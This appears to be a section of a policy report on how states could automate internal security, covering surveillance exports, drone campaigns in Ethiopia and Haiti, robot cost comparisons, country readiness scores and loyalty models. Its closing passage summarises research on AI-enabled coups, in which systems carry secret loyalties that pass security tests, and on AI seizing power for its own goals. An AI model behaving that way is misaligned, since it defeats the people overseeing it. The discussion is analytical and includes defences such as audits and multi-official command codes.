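Zimbabwe's purchases are harder to trace after the agreements were signed. In 2018 its government agreed that CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company, would help build a national database of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. The government signed a separate agreement with Hikvision for border posts. Privacy International notes that by March 2020 Huawei had reportedly received $20 million to begin a grid of street cameras, part of a five-year, $100 million project.

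Those five years are over, and it is unclear how much of the grid has been built. The known payment covers a fifth of the budget. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reported that cameras were going up in cities where the opposition was strong. The government may have chosen those cities for that reason, but Zimbabwe's opposition is strongest in the big cities, where any government would put cameras first.

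### Do buyers become less democratic?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who linked Chinese police purchases to unrest, have also studied exports. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) documents 1,636 sales of surveillance AI to 136 countries between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. The economists began with a list of sources compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals.

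The economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots, to separate interest in surveillance from interest in new technology generally. China's surveillance exports leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, while American exports did not. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy, so cheap finance alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

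Autocracies and weak democracies were also seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when domestic unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimates are only on the edge of statistical significance, but the economists found no similar rise in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

Beraja and colleagues measured whether buyers became less democratic using an index of election fairness, which covers matters such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections became less fair between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. This does not show that the purchases caused the decline. The economists think both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's decision to tighten control, and such governments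 also imported more Chinese weapons during unrest. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline.

In the same paper, one of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers. If imports had nothing to do with democratisation, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

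Another weakness of the data is that the economists counted announced deals, so a network with dead cameras and no technicians, like Uganda's, counts the same as one that works. If many buyers' systems are in the same condition, the purchases are better evidence of what governments wanted than of what they gained.

### Ethiopia's imported drones

Some poor governments have acquired armed drones, which can attack as well as watch. Ethiopia's government went to war with the rulers of its northern region of Tigray in November 2020. Many Tigrayan soldiers joined the other side and the government detained others, so the army lost troops when it needed them. The government bought armed drones abroad, which researchers identified as Turkish, Iranian and Chinese models. In late 2021 Tigrayan forces advanced towards the capital, Addis Ababa, then retreated under air attack. Many analysts thought the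 drones had been decisive.

This may be the clearest case of imported machines making up for soldiers' defections, although the army also recruited heavily at the time. The drones still had human operators, but a few crews at an air base could attack targets that would otherwise have taken many infantrymen to reach.

The crews also killed many civilians. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, in Tigray, killed at least 56, according to aid workers. After fighting broke out in the Amhara region in 2023, the UN human rights office counted 248 civilians killed by drones there between August and December. The Amhara insurgency continued into 2025 despite the strikes; drones of this kind can destroy a convoy or a camp but cannot hold a town.

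### Haiti's drones and the men who hold the ground

Haiti's government uses smaller drones against gangs, often in densely populated neighbourhoods. It is an interim government, and gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, so it is more weak than autocratic. In 2025 Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a Task Force outside the normal oversight of the national police. The Task Force attacks gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives. It works with Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater.

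Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead reportedly included 43 adults and 17 children who did not belong to criminal groups, according to its statement, reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026). These 60 people were about 5 percent of the total, but no court tried the other 1,183. In September 2025 a drone exploded where a gang leader was handing out gifts to children, killing nine of the children.

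Later figures are not directly comparable. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports that Prince's Task Force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026, which suggests that one "operation" often includes several strikes, or that Human Rights Watch missed many. The UN mission in Haiti found that drones had killed or injured at least 69 more people outside the gangs in the first three months of 2026, according to *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince's 'Drone War' in Haiti* (Common Dreams, 2026). *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (Il Post, 2026) reports that in December relatives and gang members described hundreds of civilian deaths. Gang members have reason to exaggerate, but the UN's Haiti office said early in 2026 that it had seen no sign of anyone investigating the deaths, so the government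 has little evidence to rebut their claims.

Prince told CNN that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and that drones and quicker air support had ended this. But he missed his goal of reopening the road from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien within a year. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the strikes had put gangs in the capital on the defensive while gang activity spread elsewhere (*US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*, The Straits Times, 2026).

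Retaking territory in Haiti still required people. Arab News' *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as last…* (2026) reports that El Salvador sent more than 2,000 troops in late October to look for four missing airmen, and that the troops helped to recapture the national stadium. A UN-backed force was also trying to reach 5,500 troops. So Haiti has automated very little, and has instead hired foreigners and given them, or the police beside them, weapons that kill from a distance.

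### Why a police robot is harder to export than a car

AiMOGA, a robot company backed by the Chinese carmaker Chery, hopes to sell police robots in Middle Eastern and South-East Asian countries where heat or rain makes directing traffic miserable. Zhang Guibing, one of its executives, told Reuters that this would be more complicated than exporting a car. According to The Standard, a police robot must work with the local force's computer systems, pass certification and, because it carries cameras, comply with data protection rules.

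Data protection would be the smallest of these obstacles in most dictatorships, because they can waive their own rules. Computer systems are probably the largest. A robot that checks faces needs a working network and an up-to-date list of wanted people, and a city with broken cables can't provide either. A city that already has a Huawei command centre might find another Chinese machine easier to connect. Heat and rain make a robot attractive to police, but they can also interfere with its sensors, as SUPCON admits of the robots in Hangzhou.

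Price also matters. Suppose a low-income state wants a robot to direct traffic at one junction from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day, the same hours as the robots in Hangzhou. Covering those 77 hours a week would take about 1.6 officers working 48 hours each. The robot price used below is within the range given earlier for Chinese humanoids, and the other costs are assumptions.

| | 1.6 officers | One robot |
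|---|---|---|
| Purchase | nothing | $50,000 |
| Pay, or repairs and software | $150 a month each | $7,500 a year |
| Other costs | $900 a year each for housing, training and equipment | $1,000 a year for power and data |
| Total over five years | about $21,700 | $92,500 |

The robot costs more than four times as much as the officers, even if it can do the whole job and nobody has to guard it. If it lasted ten years, it would still cost about three times as much. Even if the robot were donated, its running costs alone would be about twice the cost of the officers. The robot would break even only if an officer cost about $11,500 a year, close to the $12,000 assumed earlier for a foreign guard in the Gulf.

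A ruler who feared his police might pay the extra cost of traffic robots, which is about $14,000 a year for each junction. At that rate, 1,000 robots would add about $14 million a year. That is about 6 percent of Uganda's 2023–24 police budget of 830.6 billion shillings, or about $220 million. A frightened government could afford this, but traffic robots would not protect it from a crowd.

Cameras are a better buy. Uganda's network cost about $22,000 per camera, including the command centre. Keeping an officer on watch at one spot around the clock would cost about $9,500 a year under the same assumptions, so a camera that needed no repairs would pay for itself in under two and a half years. But Uganda would never have hired 20,000 officers to watch those spots, so the cameras added to the police budget.

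### Dependence on the supplier

A government that buys a machine also relies on whoever can repair it. Ugandan motor dealers told the government in July 2026 that they sometimes waited five months for number plates, and one company had about 1,000 motorcycles stuck in storage without them, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*. Officials blamed disrupted imports, and the minister for works and transport said the delays had harmed national security. The Russian company also cited shipping problems, The Independent (Uganda)'s *Russian firm says it can install 1,500 digital plates daily* (2026) reports. A similar shortage of robot batteries during an uprising could bring down a government.

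Software makes the buyer dependent for longer, because usually only the supplier can update it. Data may be even harder to get back. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* reports that Uganda has not published its contract with Huawei and that it is unclear how much data the company keeps. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) claimed that CloudWalk was storing and processing Zimbabwean voters' biometric data in China. If so, a foreign company holds facial data that both the ruling party and its opponents would much rather control themselves. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* describes such arrangements as the leasing of African sovereignty.

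A ruler who cut his police because he trusted imported machines would depend on a foreign company and its government instead of on his own police. If the supplier withdrew, he would be as short of enforcers as if an attack had disabled the machines.

A ruler might still be better off depending on a foreign supplier than on local police, who may have relatives among the protesters. The supplier also has a reason to keep the system running, because it wants the next contract. No Chinese company is known to have switched off a client's cameras in a crisis. A ruler can also reduce the risk by buying from several countries, as Ethiopia did with its drones, but only if the systems can run separately. Uganda has systems from Huawei and a Russian supplier, but the Russian system relies on Huawei's cameras, so a failure in the Huawei network would disrupt both.

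Haiti depends on its supplier, Vectus, for people as well as equipment. Vectus sent nearly 200 staff under a one-year contract, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones. If Vectus staff do, the government could lose the ability to fly its drones when the contract ends, even if it still has plenty of them.

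## Comparing the candidates: how to measure readiness

No public index measures how ready a state is to automate internal security. Several measure something close to one of the five factors, but most leave out the machines, the money or the places that matter here. They also tend to give higher scores to governments that publish a lot about themselves.

### Indicators for the five factors

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, has the best figures on robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total. The United States followed with almost 38,500, Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. These figures count the robots that factories bought, not the robots that a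 country can make. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of those installed in China. MERICS gives a much higher figure for Chinese production, 556,000, which probably includes exports, the output of foreign-owned factories and some machines that IFR does not count.

IFR also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (IFR, 2026) reports 2024 densities of 267 in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, although Asia has the largest robot industry of the three. Density also reflects years of past purchases, whereas new installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Total output is a better guide for police purposes, because a ministry that wants 10,000 machines needs a large supplier, regardless of how many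 people work in the country's other factories.

Both measures leave out drones, which Russia and Iran make best, and IFR's September release has no figures for Russia, Iran, Israel or the Gulf states. A better indicator would count the drones, cameras and ground robots a state makes each year and the share of their parts that it imports. Outsiders can estimate this for Russia only because Ukraine collects the wreckage.

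Government debts and deficits, which the International Monetary Fund publishes, are a poor guide to which states could afford police machines. Japan's government has one of the highest debts in the world relative to its economy, and Russia's debt is low. Yet Japan could buy 10,000 police robots far more easily than the Russian interior ministry, which cannot pay its officers enough to keep them. Savings, such as the Gulf states' investment funds, also matter. So does the level of government that pays, since indebted local governments fund most of China's domestic security. The most useful figure would be what the security services have left for equipment after paying wages, but governments seldom publish it.

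The share of residents whom police can identify automatically from a face or a phone would be a more useful measure of surveillance than cameras per person. The World Bank estimates how many people in each country have no official identity document, but this does not show whether police can search the registry with a photograph. On the highest estimate, China has one camera for every two people, while Russia has one for every 146 and Uganda roughly one for every 9,000. Uganda's figure counts cameras the police installed, including any that no longer work. The ratio is also a poor guide to surveillance in Hebron, where a few checkpoints and a complete registry cover almost everyone.

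The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* index covers 176 countries and lists the kinds of AI surveillance each government uses and who supplies them. At least 75 of them used AI surveillance, according to *Watching the Watchers*, a summary of Carnegie's original report. The index relies on data from 2018 and 2019, before Chinese police adopted language models and before Russia's war in Ukraine. It does not distinguish lawful from unlawful uses, and it shows which technologies a country has but not how much of the country they cover.

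Police vacancies and the size of the working-age population help measure a state's need for manpower. Population forecasts are reliable about 15 years ahead because the future recruits have already been born. But a shrinking population creates a shortage only if young people have better options, and MERICS puts youth unemployment in China at around 17 percent. Vacancy rates can also mislead. South Korea, for example, has few vacant posts but too few riot police on its busiest days. Neither indicator measures a dictator's distrust of the security forces, which is the strongest reason for a dictator to want machines. Past refusals of orders are a rough sign of it, but a ruler may since have dismissed everyone who refused.

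### Measuring restraint

Two organisations rate the limits on governments every year, and they disagree sharply about the United States. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, uses expert ratings of elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) lowered the American score for liberal democracy by 24 percent in one year, moving the country from 20th to 51st out of 179. The World Justice Project, an American advocacy group, ranked the country 27th of 143 for the rule of law in 2025 and 30th in 2026 (The Indian Express, *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026*, 2026). Its index combines more than 215,000 household surveys with 3,400 surveys of experts and practitioners (The Straits Times, *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking*, 2026). The two may disagree because ordinary people's experience of the law probably changes more slowly than relations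 between a president and Congress.

The comparison should also use the World Justice Project's ranks for constraints on government powers instead of its overall ranks, which give credit for order and security that a police state can provide. In 2026 it ranked China 92nd overall, only four places behind India, where voters can remove the government, and well ahead of Russia at 121st. On constraints on government powers, the World Justice Project (2025) ranked the United States 36th, nine places below its overall rank.

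V-Dem's separate scores for legislative and judicial constraints on the executive are more informative still. Between 2024 and 2025, the American legislative score fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the judicial score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. These figures suggest that opponents of a new federal police machine would get more help from the courts than from Congress. The fall may be understated, because V-Dem rates elections only in years that have them, so its 2025 score still uses ratings of the 2024 vote.

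National scores cannot reflect the rules on particular machines, which differ between cities such as San Francisco and Dallas. They also average over people with different rights. A score for Israel mainly describes the position of its citizens, who do not have to pass through Hebron's checkpoints.

### General AI indices

The best-known general index of government AI is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). It rates 195 countries on 69 indicators of how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, which is different from readiness to automate internal security. The United States ranks first, China 8th, Saudi Arabia 15th, Israel 16th, the UAE 19th, Russia 49th, Iran 76th and Uganda 113th.

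The component scores are a poor guide to police technology, even though the overall order looks sensible. For public sector adoption, the index gives the UAE 97 out of 100, Uganda and Israel 71, Russia 70 and China 49. Uganda's 22-point lead over China would be absurd in a ranking of police technology, but this score measures policies that encourage AI, AI projects that governments have expanded, and online public services. China also scores higher than the United States on governance, 91 to 83, because that score is based on published principles and structures for AI, not on whether courts can stop the police.

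Iida and colleagues acknowledge that the index probably scores China too low, because outsiders have limited data on what its government deploys. They replaced their December 2025 edition in January after finding incorrect scores. Even on ordinary office use, two indices can contradict each other. Oxford Insights gives France 97 for public sector adoption, but Euronews reports that France came last in a survey of public servants, nearly half of whom had never used AI at work. Google sponsored that survey, which questioned 3,335 people in ten countries, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

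### The scores

The scores below are this report's own judgement, based on the evidence about each country. A 0 means the factor would stop a state from automating much, a 1 means it is a serious weakness, a 2 means it is adequate with gaps, and a 3 means it is a strength. Restraint is scored in reverse, so a 3 means law and politics hardly restrain the government.

| | Manufacturing | Capital | Surveillance | Need | Lack of restraint | Sum | Lowest |
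|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Israel (occupied territories) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Russia | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| UAE | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Iran | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Uganda | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

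Uganda represents the poorer autocracies. The table has no row for the European Union, whose limits on live face recognition would probably give its members a 0 or 1 in the restraint column.

Some of these scores are debatable. Iran gets only 1 for need because its forces obeyed in January 2026, although a government facing that much anger might reasonably worry that they won't obey next time. The UAE also gets 1 because it can hire foreigners. Saudi Arabia gets 2 for surveillance mainly because its interior ministry already runs identity records and travel permits through one online platform, Absher. Much less is known about how its police use cameras.

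### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

China has the highest total score, followed by Israel and Russia, which are tied, and then the two Gulf states. But adding the scores lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another, and that doesn't make sense for restraint. Uganda gets half its points from its weak courts, which don't help it buy robots.

Ranking states by their weakest factor changes the order considerably. Israel moves up to first place because it has no score below 2. China drops into a six-way tie with the UAE, Russia, Iran, South Korea and the United States because it has so many willing recruits. Saudi Arabia falls from joint fourth to joint last with Uganda because it makes almost none of the machines it would need. This method is too harsh, since a rich country can import what it doesn't make. A fair ranking would fall somewhere between this one and the original.

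A single point can change a country's rank. If China's capital score were 1, which its local governments' debts could justify, it would tie with Israel and Russia on the sum. Raising Saudi Arabia's manufacturing score from 0 to 1 would give it the same total and move it out of last place on the other measure. Only Uganda's position is secure, since adding a point to each of its scores would only bring it level with Iran, South Korea and the United States.

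Israel's lead on the lowest-score method also depends on which territory its row covers. If the row covered Israel as a whole, restraint would score 1, because Israeli voters and judges protect citizens better than they protect Palestinians. Israel would then join the tie, and no state would have a lowest score above 1.

Leaving out restraint gives a rough measure of what each state could do if nothing held it back. China and Israel then tie on 9, and Russia, South Korea and the United States tie on 8, ahead of both Gulf states on 7. The gap in the full table between Russia and the two democracies it ties with here, South Korea and the United States, therefore comes entirely from law and politics.

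Other technology rankings also depend on how their makers combine the numbers. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares 36 countries, uses weights chosen by a panel of experts, and small countries such as Singapore rank higher when it includes per-person figures as well as totals.

### A ranking for each stage

The three stages of automation require different strengths. For assistance, a state mainly needs money and a surveillance network, since it can buy the machines and few laws prevent police from watching. Substitution also requires need, meaning a reason to replace people. Independence requires all five factors, because a ruler who got his machines from a foreign supplier would still depend on that supplier. The full table above is therefore also the ranking for independence.

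| | Assistance: sum | Assistance: lowest | Substitution: sum | Substitution: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Israel (occupied territories) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Russia | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| UAE | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Iran | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| United States | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Uganda | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Five states tie for the lead in assistance. Police already use these machines, so we can break the tie by observing how widely they use them. China uses cameras and police software on a far larger scale than the other four.

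For substitution, Israel and Saudi Arabia lead on both methods, and South Korea joins them when only the lowest score counts. But the best evidence of substitution comes from China, where police departments hired fewer officers after buying face recognition. China scores 1 for need because the measure defines need as a shortage of people. A department with plenty of applicants may still prefer software if it is cheaper, so that score is probably too low at this stage.

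On independence, China ranks first by total score, and Israel ranks first when states are compared by their lowest score. Israel's lead means less than it seems, because even if it fully automated security in the West Bank, its government would still depend on Israeli voters and an army of Israeli citizens.

The scale compares these nine states with one another as they are in 2026, so China's total of 12 out of 15 does not mean that it is four-fifths of the way to automating internal security. No machine now in police service can clear a crowd, so all nine states may still be very far from full automation.

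### No way to check the answer

The usual way to test an index is to compare it with outcomes, for example by checking whether borrowers with low credit ratings default more often. No state is known to have reached independence, so there are no outcomes to compare these scores with. Checking them against the country evidence would not test them either, because they came from that evidence.

Ethiopia's civil war counts against the measure. Ethiopia would have ranked near the bottom because it had little money, no large drone industry of its own and a thin surveillance network. But its need was desperate and foreign suppliers were willing to sell, and imported drones helped the government survive in 2021 after many of its soldiers had changed sides. The war was fought against columns of troops, so it may be a poor guide to controlling crowds. But it suggests that a frightened government can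 skip several steps that the scores treat as necessary.

Announcements can make a state's scores too high. A 2017 ranking of police forces by their published plans would have put Dubai near the top, but Dubai's latest count of robots covers only office programs. Secrecy has the opposite effect in China, where outsiders learn about some systems only when a procurement document turns up online. The UAE's scores are therefore more likely to be too high than China's. Contracts, audited accounts and staffing figures are better evidence than exhibitions, and the tiny revenue of Dubai's patrol-robot maker was more informative than any exhibit.

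Need and intent are the hardest to observe. Before January 2026 nobody outside Iran could be sure that the Basij would fire on crowds across the country, and Iran's leaders may not have been sure either. A ruler who doubts his police has a strong reason to hide it, since publicising the doubt might encourage them to desert. Analysts can try to infer distrust from what he buys, but using that distrust to predict his purchases would be circular.

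Substitution is easier to check than independence, because abolished posts show up in budgets. If Saudi Arabia or South Korea cuts riot police over the next few years and says that machines have taken over their work, that will partly support the scores. If China does so first, despite its millions of applicants, the need column should have much less weight than it has here.

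## What early adopters would change for authoritarian governments elsewhere

The comparison above scored six autocracies, but V-Dem counted 92 at the end of 2025, against 87 democracies. Most of the 92 make no robots, and many are poor, so they would have to wait for richer states to try the machines first. According to Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian and world politics, V-Dem classes 35 of them as closed autocracies, where the ruler faces no multiparty election, and 57 as electoral autocracies, including Russia, where multiparty elections are held but are not free and fair. About 74 percent of the world's population lives in an autocracy, up from 50 percent in 2005.

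Police robots had no part in the rise of autocracy. V-Dem lists 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Their governments' most common tactics are censoring the media (32 countries) and repressing civil society (30), which rely more on regulators and prosecutors than on riot police. Early adopters would therefore probably do little to create new autocracies. They could do more for authoritarian resilience, the ability of an undemocratic government to survive protest, coups and elite splits. Only 18 countries were democratising in 2025, down from 27 in 2005. But 70 percent of autocracies that start to democratise succeed, so a ruler who wants to avoid democracy does best to stop the process before it begins.

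### When enforcers refuse orders

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth think defection by security forces explains much of the gap.

An armed crowd threatens the soldier who faces it. Joining the rebels is also dangerous, because they might kill him and the government might punish him as a deserter. An unarmed crowd threatens him less, and shooting at it could have worse personal and political consequences for him. Violence against unarmed people can also cause what Stephan and Chenoweth call backfire, in which more protesters come into the streets, the government's supporters divide and other countries impose sanctions.

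E-International Relations' review of their 2011 book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that defections by security forces raise a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent. If that is a relative increase, a campaign with a 40 percent chance would rise to 64 percent. If it means percentage points, the same campaign would be almost certain to win. Levine adds in his notes on the book that 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved such defections, and that a diverse movement is more likely to include people with personal ties to the security forces.

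These figures probably overstate how much defection causes success. Soldiers also desert rulers who already look finished, and people may choose peaceful methods where the government is weak. The data stop in 2006, and by Chenoweth's later count fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 have succeeded. Success rates fell without automated riot police, so governments have evidently found other ways to survive protest. Stephan and Chenoweth also accept that a campaign could be weaker when protesters and their opponents differ in language, religion or culture, as was probably the case in Bahrain.

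Replacing soldiers with machines would remove backfire inside the security forces, because machines have no relatives among the protesters and don't fear a later trial. The public and foreign governments would still be angry, and a video of a robot killing a demonstrator might make them angrier.

### Does digital repression keep dictators in power?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that rely more on digital tools, from internet shutdowns to AI surveillance, face a lower risk of protest. A related article by the three, quoted in Democracy Digest, used data from V-Dem and the Mass Mobilization Project, a database of protests.

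Digital repression did not replace violence. Frantz and colleagues found that governments that relied more on it also relied more on torture and imprisonment, presumably because surveillance helps police identify whom to arrest. This fits Xinjiang, where the platform that flagged suspects created more work for police.

The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive is much weaker. Dictatorships that used more of it lasted longer, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The data cover only a short period and dictatorships seldom fall, so a real effect would be hard to detect. Even a clear correlation could arise simply because well-organised governments both last longer and buy better software.

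Frantz and colleagues also argue that surveillance no longer needs a huge staff. They cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. But Pei estimates that China has one active informant for every 93 people, which is not much lower, even though China has more cameras than any other country. The technology may allow a ruler to employ far fewer people, but China, which has gone furthest with it, has not done so.

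The political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu used game theory to model what happens when technology improves, and they summarise their model in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022). New technology makes it easier for people to organise protests, but it also helps governments find the organisers. A government that expects protests to become easier to organise has more reason to act before they start, so it increases preventive repression, meaning efforts to identify, monitor and neutralise opponents before they become a threat. The model predicts that autocrats will get better at this.

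The model gives a reason to expect more prevention, but this prediction depends on the model's assumptions and is not a measurement. If it is right, governments would depend less on the loyalty of their security forces even without robots, because arresting organisers takes far fewer willing officers than stopping a crowd. A government that stopped every protest it could foresee would face only unexpected ones, like those that surprised Beijing in November 2022.

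### Ten units and a ruler

Suppose a ruler has ten units of enforcers and keeps power if at least six obey him in a crisis. Each unit obeys with probability 0.6. If machines that always obey replace m of the units, he needs 6 − m of the remaining 10 − m units. When the human units decide independently, his chance of survival is

P(m) = Σ C(10 − m, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(10 − m − j), summed from j = 6 − m to j = 10 − m

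where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. If the human units all act together instead, they either all obey, with probability 0.6, or all refuse.

| Units replaced by machines | Survival if human units decide independently | Survival if human units act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Partial automation is very valuable to a ruler who fears scattered refusals, but in this example it does nothing for one who fears that all his forces will turn at once. Real forces are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that a crisis makes all the human units act together. With four machine units, the ruler's chance is 0.78, the average of 0.96 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 without machines. A fifth machine unit adds about 0.02, and a sixth adds 0.2. A ruler worried about a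 general mutiny therefore has little reason to stop just short of full replacement, and if he cannot get that far, he might do better to spend the money on pay.

He could also make his forces less likely to act together. Rival agencies, separate barracks and a communications blackout make it harder for one unit to learn that another has refused. If units decide independently rather than jointly, his chance rises from 0.60 to only 0.63 without machines, but from 0.60 to 0.96 with four machine units. Iran's blackout in January 2026 would have been more useful to a government that had such machines, although Iran's government relied on human forces and survived anyway.

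The example's main weakness is that it keeps the 0.6 fixed. An officer who thinks the ruler will survive has more reason to obey, so machines could make the human units more loyal. They could also make those units less loyal if the men expect the next delivery of machines to replace them.

### How the effects would spread

The most obvious way for early adopters to spread automated internal security to other authoritarian governments is to sell it, and contracts like Uganda's and Zimbabwe's already supply cameras. Frantz and colleagues explain that surveillance is easy to import because a government that once needed thousands of loyal, trained cadres can now buy a system and train a small group of officials, often at seminars sponsored by China. By 2020 Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian governments, and private Israeli companies had reportedly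 sold spying software to others, including Angola, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. Democracies' products could serve the same purpose, since Sania and colleagues found that systems from democracies and authoritarian states share many enabling features, such as police access to centralised administrative records.

Not every authoritarian government that bought automated security systems would become more repressive. Daminov, a researcher at Central European University, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically developed ones seldom used covert repression, while some underdeveloped ones used it much more. The spread of these systems is therefore a poor guide to the spread of repression.

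Few crowd-control machines have reached this market yet, partly because no seller can point to a government that such machines saved from an uprising. One success in a large capital would give sellers that example, and it would matter more to buyers than any number of exhibitions.

An early adopter could also use its machines to rescue an ally. Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain in 2011. In January 2022 a Russian-led alliance sent about 2,500 troops to Kazakhstan, where they guarded airports and government buildings while local forces put down the unrest. In the worked example with independent decisions, a patron who lent two extra units that were certain to obey would raise the ruler's chance of success from 0.63 to about 0.95, because only four of his own ten units would then have to obey. Those units could be soldiers, but with machines the patron would lose no lives, and the operators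 might not have to leave their own country. I expect this to matter more to the poorest autocracies than exports do, because they wouldn't have to buy or maintain a robot force, and a patron could move one force between several allies.

Dictators also copy one another without buying anything. Frantz and colleagues describe how autocracies learned after the Cold War to hold elections that kept them in power. After protesters who organised on social media helped to overthrow long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s, other rulers learned to control the internet. On Duck of Minerva, Roff argues that even if automated repression works only for some regimes, the precedent will attract others. But if protesters disabled a robot force on camera, other rulers might decide to keep their riot police.

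Foreign pressure could weaken too. Stephan and Chenoweth found that other countries are more likely to condemn and sanction a government for repressing a nonviolent campaign than a violent one, and that repression is especially damaging to the government when the media record it. A government that arrests organisers early gives the media much less to film. Tokson notes that autocracies may look less violent to other countries because technology lets them stop unrest before it happens. There are also fewer governments to object. V-Dem counts only 7 percent of the world's population as living in liberal democracies and no longer includes the United States among them. Governments that use similar machines on their own streets would also find it awkward to object.

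### What the ruler risks

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. Frantz and colleagues find that mass protest has since become the most frequent and destabilising threat to such leaders. Even so, a ruler who automated his police to counter protesters could make a coup easier.

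Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest case for this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. They describe three ways in which AI more capable than people could help a small group, or even one person, to seize power:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would need no human support.
- The people who build the systems could give them secret loyalties, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
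- A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is better than people at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

The paper mainly warns about democracies, where a president might use loyal machines to stay in office illegally. A dictator should worry most about the other two methods, because the head of his robot programme could use them against him.

Suppose four of the ten units are machines that answer to one commander, who obeys with probability 0.6, like any human unit. If he refuses, all four are out of action and the ruler needs all six human units to obey. The ruler's overall chance is 0.59, lower than the 0.63 he had without machines. The machines help the ruler only if the commander's probability of obeying is at least 0.64, and that assumes the commander doesn't use them against the ruler.

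Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A commenter on Roff's post suggested that democracies put cryptographic controls on the commands their automated forces accept. A dictator could do the same, for example by requiring codes from three officials before the machines move. Each of these protections gives somebody a chance to refuse, so it brings back a little of the loyalty constraint.

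One objection to the coup argument is that a coup would need AI far beyond anything in police service, and that a robot army would still depend on mechanics and power stations. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* accepts that a coup could work but doubts that the plotter would keep power. He would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time, so an AI with its own goals could take power for itself. The commenter grants that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would be some evidence that people can control such systems. A dictator who had dismissed his human forces would have a similar problem controlling his AI.

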